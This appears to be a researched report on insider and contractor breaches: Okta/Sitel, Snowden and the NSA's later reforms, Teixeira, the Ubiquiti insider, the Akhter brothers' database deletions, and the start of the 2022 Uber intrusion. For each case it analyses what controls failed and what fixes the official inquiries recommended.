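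More than a year later, the Cyber Safety Review Board still included "administrative passwords documented in a spreadsheet" in its list of badly stored credentials, without mentioning Sitel's denial. Its footnote cites the TechCrunch report under a headline that refers to a spreadsheet of accounts. In Dissent's earlier post, the headline referred to a spreadsheet of passwords, so TechCrunch had probably corrected it in the meantime.

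IT Pro reported that Demirkapi lost his job at the video-call company Zoom after he published the timeline. It also reported that British police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 on 24 March and released them while the investigation continued. Without the leak, the public would have known very little about what happened inside Sitel. In its first statement, Sitel Group (2022) had said that it acted swiftly to contain the incident and that a "worldwide cybersecurity leader" was investigating.

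### Two months before customers knew

Okta suspended the engineer's account on 21 January and began notifying customers on 22 March. Most of the delay was at Sitel, whose investigators worked until 28 February and dated their report 10 March. Sitel sent Okta a summary on 17 March and the complete report on 22 March, nine hours after Lapsus$ had published the screenshots.

Okta said it was "greatly disappointed" by how long this took, and admitted that it should have acted faster once it had the summary. The summary did not include the screenshots, which supports Okta's claim that it did not realise how serious the incident was. Sitel Group defended itself by saying it had moved quickly at the start. It wrote that its investigation was already under way when a client alerted it, and that it called in its forensic partner at 12:57 a.m. Eastern time on 21 January, about five and a half hours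 after Okta suspended the account.

Okta could have searched the SuperUser logs in January for what the engineer's account had opened around the time of the alert. A similar search in March took about a day. The results would not have proved that an intruder was responsible, but Okta could have asked the engineer about the two tenants. Okta apparently saw no reason to look because it regarded the event as a failed login.

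Okta ended its contract with Sitel. Its most relevant remedy was its decision to directly manage every outside device that connects to its support tools, so that it could investigate without asking a contractor for the evidence. Even so, another intruder got into Okta's support system by a different route in 2023.

### What the Board recommended and how it worked

The Cyber Safety Review Board advised companies to stop using text messages and phone calls as a second factor and to adopt phishing-resistant logins. Much of its report deals with phone companies. The board wanted them to treat a SIM swap as a highly privileged action and to let customers lock their numbers against swaps. A customer without good identification might have to wait up to 24 hours, so the real owner has time to object. The board also asked US regulators to require regular reports on fraudulent swaps and to penalise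 companies with lax controls.

Two other recommendations fit the Sitel case more closely. The first is to require a fresh phishing-resistant login for each sensitive transaction, such as opening a sensitive customer record or raising an account's privileges. An intruder controlling the engineer's computer remotely could not have touched the engineer's security key, so this would probably have kept the intruder out of the two tenants. It would also have interrupted legitimate work many times a day, which is a serious drawback in a support centre. A company could reduce the interruptions by asking for the key only when an engineer opens a different customer's tenant.

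The second is to hold contractors to the same security standards as the company's own staff, and to write this into the contract. For highly sensitive work, the Board suggested giving contractors' staff client-owned computers. It also wanted clients and contractors to plan and rehearse incident response together. The Board had found that some companies had never counted contractors as part of their own exposure, and that most contracts did not clearly state who was responsible for what after a breach. These gaps led to delays such as Okta's two-month wait.

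The Board could not compel anyone to testify. Of the 12 organisations it contacted that the attackers had targeted, six gave it documents or briefings, four declined and two did not reply. It also consulted 28 other bodies, including the FBI, Microsoft and Mandiant, and drew on about 130 public sources. Its leaders asked Congress for a limited power to subpoena evidence as a last resort.

The six were probably more candid because they took part voluntarily and the Board promised not to name them without permission unless the facts were already public. However, companies that agree to discuss a breach may well have handled it better than those that refuse, so the Board's finding that well-prepared organisations recovered faster could partly reflect who took part.

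The Board describes the January 2022 intrusion as a "three-stage supply chain attack" that ran from the contractor through the service provider to its customers, but names neither company. Its footnote cites only Okta's April post, so the government's report does not independently confirm Okta's figures of 25 minutes and two tenants. The Board also writes that the customers were the intruder's real target, but Okta's post reports what the intruder opened without explaining why.

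### Contractors and bribed staff since 2022

Attackers have continued to target support staff, and some have paid them for access. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customers' personal data. The criminals wanted to use the data to impersonate Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet, but it refused to pay.

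To limit the harm a bribed agent can do, a company can restrict how many customers' records an agent may open, hide details that a task does not require, and investigate agents who look up people with no open support request. Better logins do little against such an agent. The Board had recommended similar measures for staff who were deceived, arguing that defences against social engineering may need to resemble those against insiders. Bribery and deception look much the same to the company, because in both cases an employee's account is doing something the employee has permission to do.

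In November 2025, after hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published screenshots on Telegram, the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that it had dismissed an insider for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders. CrowdStrike said that nobody had compromised its systems. Like Okta's first statement in 2022, this was a narrow assurance, because an insider can share what is on his screen without anyone breaking in.

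In 2026 Google's threat analysts described a group they track as UNC6783, which mainly compromises outsourcing companies to reach their clients. They said it had targeted several dozen organisations. The hackers use live chat to send employees to fake Okta login pages, and their phishing software can copy the contents of the victim's clipboard, which may include a login code. The hackers can then register their own device with the organisation, which lets them return without deceiving anyone again. Among other things, they have stolen companies' support tickets, in which customers often describe their problems in detail and sometimes attach files.

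Phishing-resistant keys would defeat the fake page if the contractor's staff had them as well as the client's staff. The company would also have to protect the registration of new devices, for instance by requiring an existing key or a manager's approval. Otherwise an attacker could pose as an employee who has lost a device and ask the help desk to register a new one.

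## Snowden's system-administrator privileges: official inquiries and their critics

Edward Snowden was a contractor who used his own account, unlike the intruder in the Okta breach, who used a contractor's. In March 2012 he moved to Hawaii to work for the computer company Dell as a system administrator at a site of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Over the following year he copied a huge number of classified documents, and in May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong and met journalists. His supporters regard him as a whistleblower who exposed surveillance the public had a right to know about, while his critics in government and Congress say he ignored lawful ways to complain and badly damaged national security.

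The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the fullest official account of how Snowden took the files. Committee staff worked on it for two years, requested hundreds of documents and visited his last two workplaces. They did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department had identified as a possible trial witness, because they did not want to interfere with a future prosecution. They questioned officials who had read reports of interviews with his co-workers, rather than the co-workers themselves. Most of the Committee's account of his methods therefore comes from the NSA, which had the logs but had also been embarrassed by the leak. The government withheld many passages from the public version, including much of the explanation of how he got the files out of the building.

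### What the job allowed

Snowden's work included moving large numbers of files between servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. He could also change the servers themselves. In June 2012 he installed an update meant to fix a security flaw, but it crashed a group of classified servers, and several NSA sites lost access to the network.

The House Intelligence Committee concluded that Snowden began mass downloading on 12 July 2012. He first used two "scraping" programs, wget and DownThemAll, which download long lists of web pages automatically. Both were available on the NSA's classified networks because administrators had legitimate uses for them, such as copying files over a slow connection. Where internal pages were numbered consecutively, he wrote a short script to generate the list. The Committee concluded that none of his methods required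 advanced computer skills.

At this stage, Snowden's job helped him mainly by giving him access to the tools and making heavy copying look normal. The NSA had alerts for unusual network traffic, but his downloads did not trigger them because his work involved moving large amounts of data.

He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, where staff keep working files, and copied what interested him. This is the clearest case in the record of his privileges giving him material that an ordinary user could not have reached. Some of the drives belonged to people involved in hiring for a job he had applied for, and he searched them for personnel files and records of promotion decisions. The Committee also wrote that, among the documents he had already taken, he found an employment test for the NSA's hacking unit, with the answers. He passed the test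 and received an offer, but thought the pay was too low.

Snowden first saved the documents on his own network drive. Sometime in 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that the drive was much fuller than most people's and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. A clerk would find it hard to explain such a full drive, but an administrator can nearly always name a maintenance task that would account for it.

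### From the network to removable media

A file copied to a network drive is still inside the agency. To take documents home, Snowden had to put them on something he could carry, but the NSA logged every action on ordinary desktop computers connected to its network.

The Hawaii site was then replacing those desktops with "thin clients", which consist of little more than a screen and keyboard and rely on a distant server for computing and storage. It was also reusing recently bought desktops by having them run the same server-style virtual computer. In late August 2012 Snowden asked for one of these hybrids, which the Committee called "thin-on-thick". Many people at the site had them, so he did not need special approval. The Committee wrote that the arrangement "opened up a loophole" and that there was no evidence the NSA knew of it. The government has withheld the explanation of how he exploited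 it, although an NSA document cited in the footnotes is titled "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive".

Snowden's administrator role authorised him to transfer data in bulk within the network, but not to take it off the network and disclose it. The NSA apparently relied on this rule without enforcing it at his workstation.

In late March 2013 Snowden changed jobs and became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, helping the NSA defend military networks. The new job gave him access to more documents, many of which he later removed. He could read these because he was an analyst, not because he had administrator privileges. But his new desk did not have a hybrid computer, so he drove 20 minutes to his old building after hours to use the one there, though he had no work reason to go back. The NSA could have closed this route by withdrawing his access to the old workstation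 when he changed jobs, even without identifying him as a leaker.

Booz Allen began looking for Snowden on 3 June 2013, when he did not return from leave, and reported him to the NSA two days later. The first newspaper article based on his documents appeared the same day, almost 11 months after the mass downloads began.

### Whether he used colleagues' credentials

The Committee also accused Snowden of getting into files through other people's accounts, writing in its summary that he "obtained his colleagues' security credentials through misleading means". The body of the report gives a less dramatic account, in which he asked several "unwitting" co-workers for their credentials so that he could obtain information open to them but not to him. One of them later lost their security clearance and resigned.

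Snowden disputed this in a public question-and-answer session in January 2014, denying that he stole passwords or tricked his co-workers. The two accounts conflict mainly over whether he deceived colleagues to get a login, and less over whether anyone shared one. The Committee's evidence on this point is a briefing and a memorandum from the NSA, and Committee staff did not speak to the colleagues. The resignation suggests that the agency held at least one person responsible for breaking its rules, but it does not show what Snowden told that person.

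If the NSA's version is right, Snowden, who did work in IT, benefited from the same trust that the Twitter hackers exploited by posing as the IT help desk. A second login factor would make a borrowed password less useful, unless the colleague shared that factor too. The public text does not say how many documents he reached with the borrowed password, so nobody outside the government can say how much of the collection depended on it.

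Other criticism of the Committee has less to do with Snowden's access. The Intercept reported that Snowden called the report "rifled with obvious falsehoods" and pointed to work by Barton Gellman, a journalist who had covered the leak and also criticised the Committee. Critics had objected to an earlier summary that accused Snowden of exaggerating an army injury and lying about his education. The full report included some evidence in his favour on both points. Snowden also denied being in contact with Russian intelligence, but conceded that he might have been a pain to work with.

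These objections are a good reason to distrust the Committee's more colourful descriptions of Snowden, such as "misleading means". They do less to weaken its account of the scraping programs, the network drives and the hybrid computer. That account relies on the NSA's technical reconstruction, and the agency would have had little reason to invent something that reflects badly on it.

### What the figure of 1.5 million counts

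The House Intelligence Committee wrote that Snowden "removed" more than 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, the NSA's internal network and one shared by the whole intelligence community, known as JWICS. It did not include a further 374,000 blank documents that he had downloaded from an Army messaging system. The figure is often quoted as the size of the leak, but a document can be part of his collection in several ways:

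- **Accessed:** he or one of his programs opened it.
- **Copied:** he saved it somewhere, perhaps only on a drive inside the NSA.
- **Removed:** he carried it out of the building.
- **Passed on:** he gave it to a journalist or someone else.
- **Published:** a news organisation printed or described it.

The NSA found it hardest to establish what Snowden had taken. Keith Alexander, its director at the time of the leak, said in 2014 that the agency could count what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, but could not accurately count what he took with him. A server's download log can show that a file went to his account, but not whether he later copied it to a USB stick. By Alexander's account, the figure of 1.5 million documents is best read as an upper estimate of what Snowden removed.

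The Pentagon's inspector general later gave the same figure and dated the removal from August 2012 to May 2013. August 2012 was the month Snowden requested the hybrid computer, a few weeks after the mass downloads began, so the later start date may reflect when he began removing files rather than copying them. The agreement between the two reports does not strongly confirm the total, because both relied on information from the intelligence agencies.

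By August 2016, according to the Committee, news organisations had published or referred to less than a tenth of one per cent of the documents, or fewer than 1,500. The number Snowden passed on lies between that figure and the full 1.5 million. Intelligence officials sorted the collection into three tiers. The first held documents that had appeared in the media, and the second held unpublished documents that, judging by forensic analysis, Snowden would have collected along with them. Officials assessed the damage from only a small part of the collection. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents "out of an abundance of caution", not because it knew that an adversary had them.

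Snowden has insisted that he never shared the full collection with anyone. The Committee countered with a public statement by a senior Russian parliamentarian that Snowden "did share intelligence" with the Russian government. Snowden replied that the American radio network NPR had cut the man off before he could explain that he was speculating. Even an accurately translated quotation from one politician would be weak evidence that Snowden transferred a million documents. This uncertainty matters less for the question of administrator access, because even the lower counts show that one administrator could collect far more than his job required and take a good deal of it home.

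### The reforms

After the leak, the NSA drew up 40 improvements and called them "Secure the Net". In August 2013 Alexander announced that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90%, largely by automating their work. Such a cut reduces the number of people who could do what Snowden did, but it does not limit what each remaining administrator can do.

The best-known reform was the two-person rule, a form of multi-party approval. The name covers several controls. One requires two authorised people for access to a data centre or machine room, and another requires a second person when someone transfers data to removable media. Congress also directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to the system administrators in one tier of its staff and some of those in another.

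Because Snowden worked at a desk, a rule about removable media would have applied to the method the House Intelligence Committee described, while a rule about entering machine rooms would not. The Committee named three relatively simple changes that would have greatly reduced the number of files he could take, or stopped him altogether: automatically detecting malicious use of scraping programs, disabling removable media on the computers of people who did not need it, and requiring two people to control transfers to such media.

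Detecting the scraping programs looks the least reliable of these, since administrators had good reasons to run them and the NSA's existing alerts had already classified Snowden's bulk copying as normal. Disabling the drives is stronger because it does not depend on judging anyone's intentions, but some people still have to move data between systems and will need exceptions. Two-person control is intended for those exceptions, but it works only if the second person looks at what is being copied, and Snowden's colleagues in Hawaii had accepted his explanation for the full drive.

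### What the auditors found in 2016

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) was an independent check requested by Congress. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of the 40 improvements. The auditors chose seven privileged-access improvements that they considered especially important. Between January and July 2016, they visited four sites, in the Washington area, Texas, Utah and North Carolina. Government Executive (2017) reported that the public received a redacted version in June 2017, after a freedom of information request.

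| Reform | Auditors' verdict | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Done | The NSA had defined tiers of access |
| Count of system administrators | Done | It had sorted them into tiers and removed some unneeded rights |
| Two-person access to data centres | Partly done | Server racks stood unlocked at three sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done | Some high-risk users did not have it |
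| Monitoring of privileged users | Not done effectively | The technology did not cover all their activity |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done | The number rose |
| Fewer people authorised to use removable media for transfers | Not done | The number rose |

The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users shows how an organisation can report progress it has not made. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that they had used a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the agency removed privileged access from a group of users, "arbitrarily" according to its deputy chief information officer, and made them apply by email to get it back, while other privileged users did not have to reapply.

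The exercise gave the NSA its first usable count of privileged users. The auditors said the agency should have used that count as a starting point and then reduced the number. Instead, the NSA compared the count with its earlier, undocumented estimate and reported a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the people authorised to move data with removable media. The NSA's manual list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency sensibly required everyone to reapply, but it then counted the applications as a reduction from a total that it admitted it could not support. Approvals rose throughout the following year. This is probably the most serious failure the audit found, because Snowden had taken his documents out on removable media. The increase gave the NSA more people to supervise,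 though it did not necessarily weaken control, since the new process at least identified and vetted them.

The auditors found that the NSA took rights away from some people early on, but that the wider group with privileged access later grew. Two press reports that seem to conflict both fit these findings. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had culled its system administrators, while Federal Times described a failure to reduce the number of privileged users. The wider group includes network administrators and others who are not system administrators, so the audit does not directly test Alexander's promise of a 90% cut. The government withheld the numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the rise was trivial or large.

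The auditors blamed the lack of a proper plan. The deputy chief information officer told them repeatedly that the NSA had been more concerned with taking action than with first assessing particular risks. The agency asked them to soften that sentence and refer to a "sense of urgency". It argued that it had made extensive progress in a short time while keeping a complex global network running, and called the result "a good news story". The auditors accepted that the agency had acted under pressure but did not change the sentence.

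The NSA's defence has some merit for the summer of 2013, when it could not know whether another insider was already taking documents. It is much weaker for 2016, because the agency did not complete a risk assessment of its systems until April of that year, almost three years after the leak.

The audit also has limits as a test of security. The four sites were not a statistical sample, and Hawaii was not among them. The auditors checked whether the NSA had put controls in place but did not try to smuggle documents past them. The unlocked racks they found were a weakness, but Snowden had not needed to exploit them.

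### The Teixeira leak

In April 2023 authorities arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for sharing top-secret documents with a group on the chat service Discord. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the documents included intelligence on Russia's war in Ukraine. Like Snowden, Teixeira did IT work, and his job gave him access to JWICS, one of the two networks from which Snowden had taken documents a decade earlier.

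The Air Force's inspector general investigated Jack Teixeira's unit, the 102nd Intelligence Wing. According to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023), the investigators found that staff had confused access to a classified system with a "need to know", a valid work reason to read particular information. An IT specialist needs access to a system to keep it running, but that does not give him a reason to read the intelligence reports on it. Many people in the unit disregarded this distinction.

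Jack Teixeira's superiors also had warnings. The Air Force said people in his unit "failed to take proper action after becoming aware of his intelligence-seeking activities", Stars and Stripes reported. Investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing anything on. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel.

Teixeira's case clearly resembles Snowden's in Hawaii, where a colleague noticed Snowden's overfull drive and accepted his explanation. In both cases, someone saw an IT worker behaving unusually, and the worker kept his access. The warnings about Teixeira were plainer, because seeking out intelligence is harder to pass off as maintenance than storing a lot of files.

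The 2023 leak does not prove, however, that the NSA's reforms had failed, because Teixeira worked for the Air National Guard and the NSA's list covered the NSA's own networks. Congress had asked the director of national intelligence to bring a two-person rule or similar safeguards to the other intelligence agencies, so the leak does raise a question about how far the lessons of 2013 had spread. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* described an inquiry, separate from the criminal case, into the unit's working environment and its compliance with policies, procedures and standards. The inquiry was not designed to determine how far those lessons had spread.

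The two men also obtained their material differently. Snowden used administrator privileges to open colleagues' drives. According to the Air Force's published findings, the other man read material that his system access already allowed him to see. The findings do not mention special privileges to bypass anyone's permissions. Cutting the number of administrators would have made a difference in his case only if it had removed his job or his account.

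Limits on removable media would not have helped much either, because many of the leaked documents appeared online as photographs of printed pages. Requiring a second person to approve printing might have stopped some of the leaks, but it would have slowed down everyone in an intelligence unit who prints for work. The more direct remedy was to let IT staff maintain the system without being able to open most of the reports on it, and to act when one of them kept looking for intelligence he had no reason to read.

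## The Ubiquiti insider: what the criminal case established

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, stole source code from the company in December 2020, then stayed in his job and joined the team investigating the theft. Sharp, who lived in Portland, Oregon, administered Ubiquiti's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage over the internet. He also had credentials for GitHub, where Ubiquiti kept its source code.

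Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from the prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* summarised the indictment when the FBI arrested Sharp in December 2021. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, so no trial tested the details. Prosecutors called his employer only "Company-1" (SecurityWeek, *Former Ubiquiti Employee Who Posed as Hacker Sentenced to Prison*), but reporters quickly identified it as Ubiquiti.

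The fullest retelling is an episode of Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime. Its specific times and numbers mostly agree with the official documents where they overlap. Its account of what Sharp was thinking at 3 a.m. is storytelling rather than evidence.

### The downloads

Sharp took files from AWS on 10 December and from GitHub on 21 and 22 December, according to TechSpot's *Former developer of Ubiquiti confessed to stealing data*. He was interviewing for a job at another company that month.

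According to Darknet Diaries, he first logged in to AWS under his own name at about 3 a.m. and found a key that gave access to the company's other stored credentials. He logged out at 3:16. At 3:18 someone used the same key to log in from an address belonging to a commercial VPN service, which hides customers' internet addresses by routing their traffic through its own servers. The visitor checked which account the key belonged to and left.

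Sharp did much the same at GitHub on the evening of 21 December. He used his own account to look through Ubiquiti's private repositories, which store code and the history of every change to it. A minute after logging out, he came back through the VPN with a shared account that could open every project. He then copied repositories until about 5 a.m. TechTarget's *Former Ubiquiti engineer arrested for inside threat attack* gives the indictment's total as 155 repositories.

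His job already gave him access to the key and the shared account, so he did not have to break into anything. The shared account also helped hide him, because its name in a log did not identify who was using it. Phishing-resistant logins would have made no difference, just as they do little against bribed support staff.

### The logs and the investigation

Sharp then changed how long AWS kept certain logs, and Darknet Diaries reports that he cut the period to one day, after which the system deleted them automatically. This is less conspicuous than deleting logs by hand, because administrators often shorten retention periods to save on storage. He also renamed 18 of his own sessions. Prosecutors said he wanted his co-workers to look responsible, though the podcast's host was unsure whether he meant to blame them or only to hide.

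A company can guard against this by sending copies of its logs to a separate account that its cloud administrators cannot change. It can also require a second person's approval to shorten the retention period. These measures would not have stopped Sharp from copying the code, but they would have preserved evidence of who did it.

After some employees noticed strange activity, Ubiquiti put together a team to investigate. The team included Sharp, a natural choice because he knew the AWS systems well. Darknet Diaries describes him working long hours and contributing nothing useful. When colleagues identified the VPN service as Surfshark, he told them he had never used it.

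An administrator in this position can see what evidence the team has and can mislead colleagues. The obvious precaution is to keep anyone who could have used the stolen credentials off the team until someone has ruled them out. In a small cloud team, that might exclude everybody who understands the system, which is a good reason to bring in outside investigators early. Ubiquiti hired a forensic firm, but only after the investigation had found Sharp's home address.

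In January 2021, while still on the team, Sharp sent his employer an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. Half was for returning the data and half for revealing a "backdoor" into Ubiquiti's systems. The company refused to pay. He then posted some of the files on Keybase, a messaging and file-sharing service, which removed them after Ubiquiti complained.

### How investigators identified him

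Sharp's home internet connection failed while he was copying the repositories. When it came back, some of his traffic bypassed the VPN, and GitHub logged both his home IP address and the VPN's for the same shared account. He had turned on a setting meant to block all traffic if the VPN failed, and Darknet Diaries could not establish why it did not work. The logs he had shortened were at AWS, so GitHub's record remained.

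FBI agents searched his house on 24 March 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, he denied having used Surfshark before the company discovered the theft. The agents showed him records of a subscription bought through his PayPal account in July 2020, and he replied that somebody else must have used the account.

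When prosecutors announced the charges, the FBI's Michael Driscoll said of the defendant that "a simple technical glitch ended his dreams of striking it rich". It is unclear how far investigators would have got without the glitch.

They would have had some leads. Twice, Sharp had logged in under his own name a minute or two before the intruder appeared, and the first time, the intruder used a key that Sharp had just opened. Few employees can have had access to both that key and the shared GitHub account. The day after the GitHub downloads, Sharp asked a colleague whether employees could collect rewards under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The colleague found the question odd and saved the message. The extortionist also contacted a senior employee on Keybase, where Sharp had connections with other staff.

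These clues would probably have put him on a short list, but they all have innocent explanations. An administrator logs in often, sometimes at strange hours, and may be curious about bug bounties. The AWS login records might also have been deleted under the one-day rule before anyone compared them.

The better evidence depended on the outage. The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* reported that investigators linked the attacker's VPN connection to a Surfshark subscription bought with Sharp's PayPal account. But Surfshark has many customers, so the subscription meant little until there was a suspect to connect it with. Because Sharp's address had already made him a suspect, Ubiquiti also asked for his company-supplied home router. It showed that a MacBook he had not handed in had transferred about as much data that night as the thief took. Without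 the outage, Ubiquiti might well have distrusted and perhaps dismissed him, but a criminal conviction would have been much less likely.

### The false whistleblower

A few days after the search, Sharp wrote anonymously to Brian Krebs, a security journalist. He presented himself as a whistleblower who had worked on Ubiquiti's response to the breach. He claimed that an unknown hacker had gained "root" access to the company's AWS accounts, and that Ubiquiti was hiding how bad the breach was.

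Krebs published the story on 30 March 2021. Its opening, preserved in Dissent's *Whistleblower* (2021), reports the source's claim that Ubiquiti had "massively downplayed" a "catastrophic" incident to protect its share price. Sharp also claimed, according to TechSpot, that the company lacked the logs to tell what the attacker had accessed, but he had shortened the retention of some of those logs himself.

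Ubiquiti's shares fell by about 20% between 30 and 31 March, cutting its market value by more than $4 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* attributes the loss to the articles in its heading, but its text says only that the loss followed them. The articles are very likely the main cause of such a sudden fall, although prosecutors did not separate their effect from any other influences on the price in those two days.

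Ubiquiti replied on its community forum that it had "well-developed evidence" pointing to someone with "intricate knowledge of our cloud infrastructure". It could not name Sharp while the FBI was investigating.

Ubiquiti sued Krebs for defamation in 2022, as Slashdot's *Ubiquiti Files Case Against Security Blogger Krebs Over 'False Accusations'* reported. On 31 August, nine months after Sharp's arrest, Krebs on Security (2022) published an apology. Krebs wrote that Sharp, whom he did not name, had been his sole source, that he no longer had faith in the information, and that he had decided to remove the articles.

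When an administrator commits a crime and then goes to the press about it, his account is unusually hard to check. If Krebs had asked, colleagues would have confirmed that his source had worked on the response. A second source might have helped, but Ubiquiti could say little during the investigation, and most employees would not have known who the thief was.

The withdrawn story correctly reported that someone with administrator access had taken a large amount of confidential data and demanded a ransom. In January, Ubiquiti had told customers only about unauthorized access to systems "hosted by a third-party cloud provider", which was accurate but could suggest that the provider was at fault. The criminal case did not settle whether that notice was misleading.

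### The sentence and the "security drill"

In May 2023 Judge Katherine Polk Failla sentenced Sharp to six years in prison for damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. Inner City Press reported that his plea agreement gave a sentencing range of 97 to 121 months, so the sentence was about two years below the minimum. The judge also ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution. TechSpot reported that Ubiquiti spent more than $1.5 million on the aftermath, which suggests that the restitution covered the company's direct costs and not its shareholders' losses.

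Sharp had asked for no prison time. He called the theft an "unsanctioned security drill" that had left Ubiquiti safer, and said the chief executive, Robert Pera, had prevented him from fixing security problems. Failla answered that "it was not up to Mr. Sharp to play God in this circumstance". Slashdot's *Ex-Ubiquiti engineer behind breathtaking data theft gets 6-year prison term* quotes a memo in which prosecutors called him an "inveterate liar and data thief".

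The evidence is strongly against Sharp's claim that he was running a security drill. Testing an employer's defences does not require renaming sessions after colleagues or demanding nearly $2 million, and Sharp had earlier admitted that he acted for financial gain. He may still have been right about some of the weaknesses. One employee could apparently read the source code, open the stored credentials and change the log settings, and nobody stopped him while he copied 155 repositories.

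The court documents describe in detail what Sharp did and when. Prosecutors did not have to explain why Ubiquiti let an administrator shorten its logs, how many people could use the shared GitHub account or whether any alarm had gone off. As the victim, Ubiquiti was under no pressure in the criminal case to answer these questions, and no regulator published a report on its controls as New York's regulator did on Twitter's.

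### The Akhter brothers

A more recent case involved a simpler failure, an account left open after a dismissal. The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that sold software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Prosecutors again called the employer "Company-1", but Bloomberg identified it as Opexus, which dismissed both men in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes the next hour and a half almost minute by minute.

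| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus disables Sohaib's Windows account; his VPN access is also off |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to log in and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the database server's logs |
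| 5:52 p.m. | By now he has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files to a USB drive from his work laptop |

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted his brother Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Sims reported in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb had written letters from prison trying to withdraw his plea.

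The court had planned to sentence Sohaib on 9 September. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated in July 2026, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December without specifying which brother it is for.

When it announced the verdict, the department wrote that "the brothers" deleted the databases, but the indictment attributes every deletion to Muneeb. The difference matters for judging the employer's controls. Opexus successfully cut off Sohaib's access as it fired him. If it had done the same with Muneeb, he could not have deleted the databases that afternoon.

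Sims wrote that the company forgot about Muneeb. That may be because Opexus had planned the dismissal around Sohaib. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a background check on Sohaib by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had brought up the brothers' criminal history. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access computers, including a government one, without permission. Alternatively, Opexus may have disabled Muneeb's account but not ended a connection he already had open, since he told his brother that he was "still connected". A company therefore has to end a departing administrator's sessions as well as disable the account, and should do both before the dismissal meeting starts.

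Opexus hired Mandiant to investigate, as Sitel had, and Bloomberg saw Mandiant's report. *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025) includes an extract from the report, which describes Muneeb deleting one database and then 33 others during the meeting with human resources. The indictment puts his first access about five minutes after the dismissal. Both accounts can be right if the meeting continued after Opexus told the brothers they had lost their jobs. Mandiant's version is more embarrassing for Opexus, because its staff were talking to Muneeb while he deleted the databases.

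A rule requiring a second administrator to approve the deletion of a database would have been a useful backstop at Opexus, but the second administrator could have been Muneeb's twin, Sohaib. On 1 February, Muneeb had asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in the agency's database and gave it to him. By the afternoon of 18 February, though, Sohaib could no longer have approved anything, so Muneeb would have needed the consent of someone who still worked at Opexus.

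The Record, citing Bloomberg, reported that because of the deletions, some agencies permanently lost all the public-records requests they had received between 14 and 18 February. That four-day gap would fit a last usable backup from 14 February, in which case backups saved most of the older data. Court documents do not describe the backups, and they mention password storage only because the brothers stole some passwords. Sohaib was able to retrieve a complainant's actual password, which suggests that the system made a serious lapse by keeping at least some passwords in readable form.

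Closing the accounts on time would not have recovered anything the brothers had already copied. Prosecutors said Muneeb transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to his own devices and tried them on other websites. He got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times, according to the indictment, and on 1 December 2025, more than nine months after his dismissal, he booked a plane ticket with a victim's airline miles.

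## The 2022 Uber intrusion: the intruder's account against the company's

Unlike Nickolas Sharp, who had administrator rights at Ubiquiti from the start, the person who broke into the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022 began with an outside contractor's login. He ended up with screenshots of Uber's cloud, email and security consoles. On 15 September he told staff about the breach in a Slack message, which 9to5Mac's *Uber hacker claims to have full control of company’s cloud-based servers* reproduces: "I announce i am a hacker and uber has suffered a data breach."

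He also contacted the New York Times and several security researchers and explained how he had done it. Uber published its own explanation four days later. Board Cybersecurity's *2022-09-19 Uber Technologies, Inc Cybersecurity Incident* (2022) records that Uber notified the US securities regulator the same day. The two accounts broadly agree on how he got past the login and on several of the systems he reached, but they differ on what happened in between. The intruder said he found an administrator's password for Uber's vault in a shared folder, while Uber wrote only that he "accessed several other employee accounts".

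### Wearing down a contractor

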